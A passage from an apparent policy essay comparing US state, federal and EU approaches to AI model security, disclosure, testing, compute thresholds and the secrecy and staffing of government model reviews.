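California and New York would allow this as long as the company described its security honestly and did what it described. The company could also pass its annual audit in Illinois. The federal testers would examine the model's hacking skills and might never ask about the company's servers. Under the Accord, the auditor would check whether the company's controls on its model were working. Only the EU code would clearly require better security, because its signatories must aim to stop both non-state attackers and insiders.

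Disclosure requirements mainly help people who can act on the information, such as customers, investors and competitors. Testing requirements can reveal problems that the company missed or hid, but they protect nobody unless someone fixes those problems. Neither requirement does much about a company that openly chooses weak security and still keeps its customers, so the law has to set a minimum security standard for that case.

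### Would fixed standards go out of date?

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants federal agencies to set and enforce minimum standards based on the best practices that emerge from industry. It criticizes SB 53 as hard to keep current. From January 2027, a California department will each year recommend changes to the law's definitions, but only the legislature can adopt them.

National Law Review makes the opposing case that rules prescribing every safeguard could quickly become obsolete, so independent assessment may work better. Ball warned in June that a safety standard issued the next day might be irrelevant by September. Delaying a model's release is also expensive, because developers earn back much of its cost in the few months before competitors catch up.

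These objections are strong against a detailed list of tests or tools, but weaker against a rule that names the attackers a company must keep out. A hacking benchmark that was hard in January may be too easy by June. A requirement to stop criminal gangs and insiders will still make sense in three years, even if the necessary defences change. A regulator could set the goal in law, update the list of defences every few months, and have outside red teams check whether the defences work.

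The thresholds that decide which developers a law covers can become outdated. De Mooy points out that developers can stay below a training computation threshold by using more efficient methods, or add abilities later with little extra computation. The threshold is still a useful first filter because a company can calculate in advance how much computation it will use. But regulators should also be able to cover a model based on evidence of what it can do.

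Secrecy is the more serious danger in the present federal system. Some secrecy is necessary, because a published hacking benchmark would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass it. But governments have long regulated encryption exports by publishing technical thresholds, such as key lengths, while keeping their assessment methods classified. De Mooy wants a similar system for AI models, with public criteria for which models need review, a time limit on reviews, after which the company may release the model, written reasons for any restriction, and a right of appeal. The government would also publish annual figures on how many models it reviewed and what it decided.

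These demands are modest, and meeting them would answer much of Ball's complaint about licensing without giving up the tests. Finding people who can write a good standard and keep it current would be harder. Ball said in June that nobody he knew in the administration had worked on frontier AI, and the head of CAISI resigned in July after three months. Without experienced staff, an agency will probably either copy what the companies already do or refuse releases because it cannot judge the risk.
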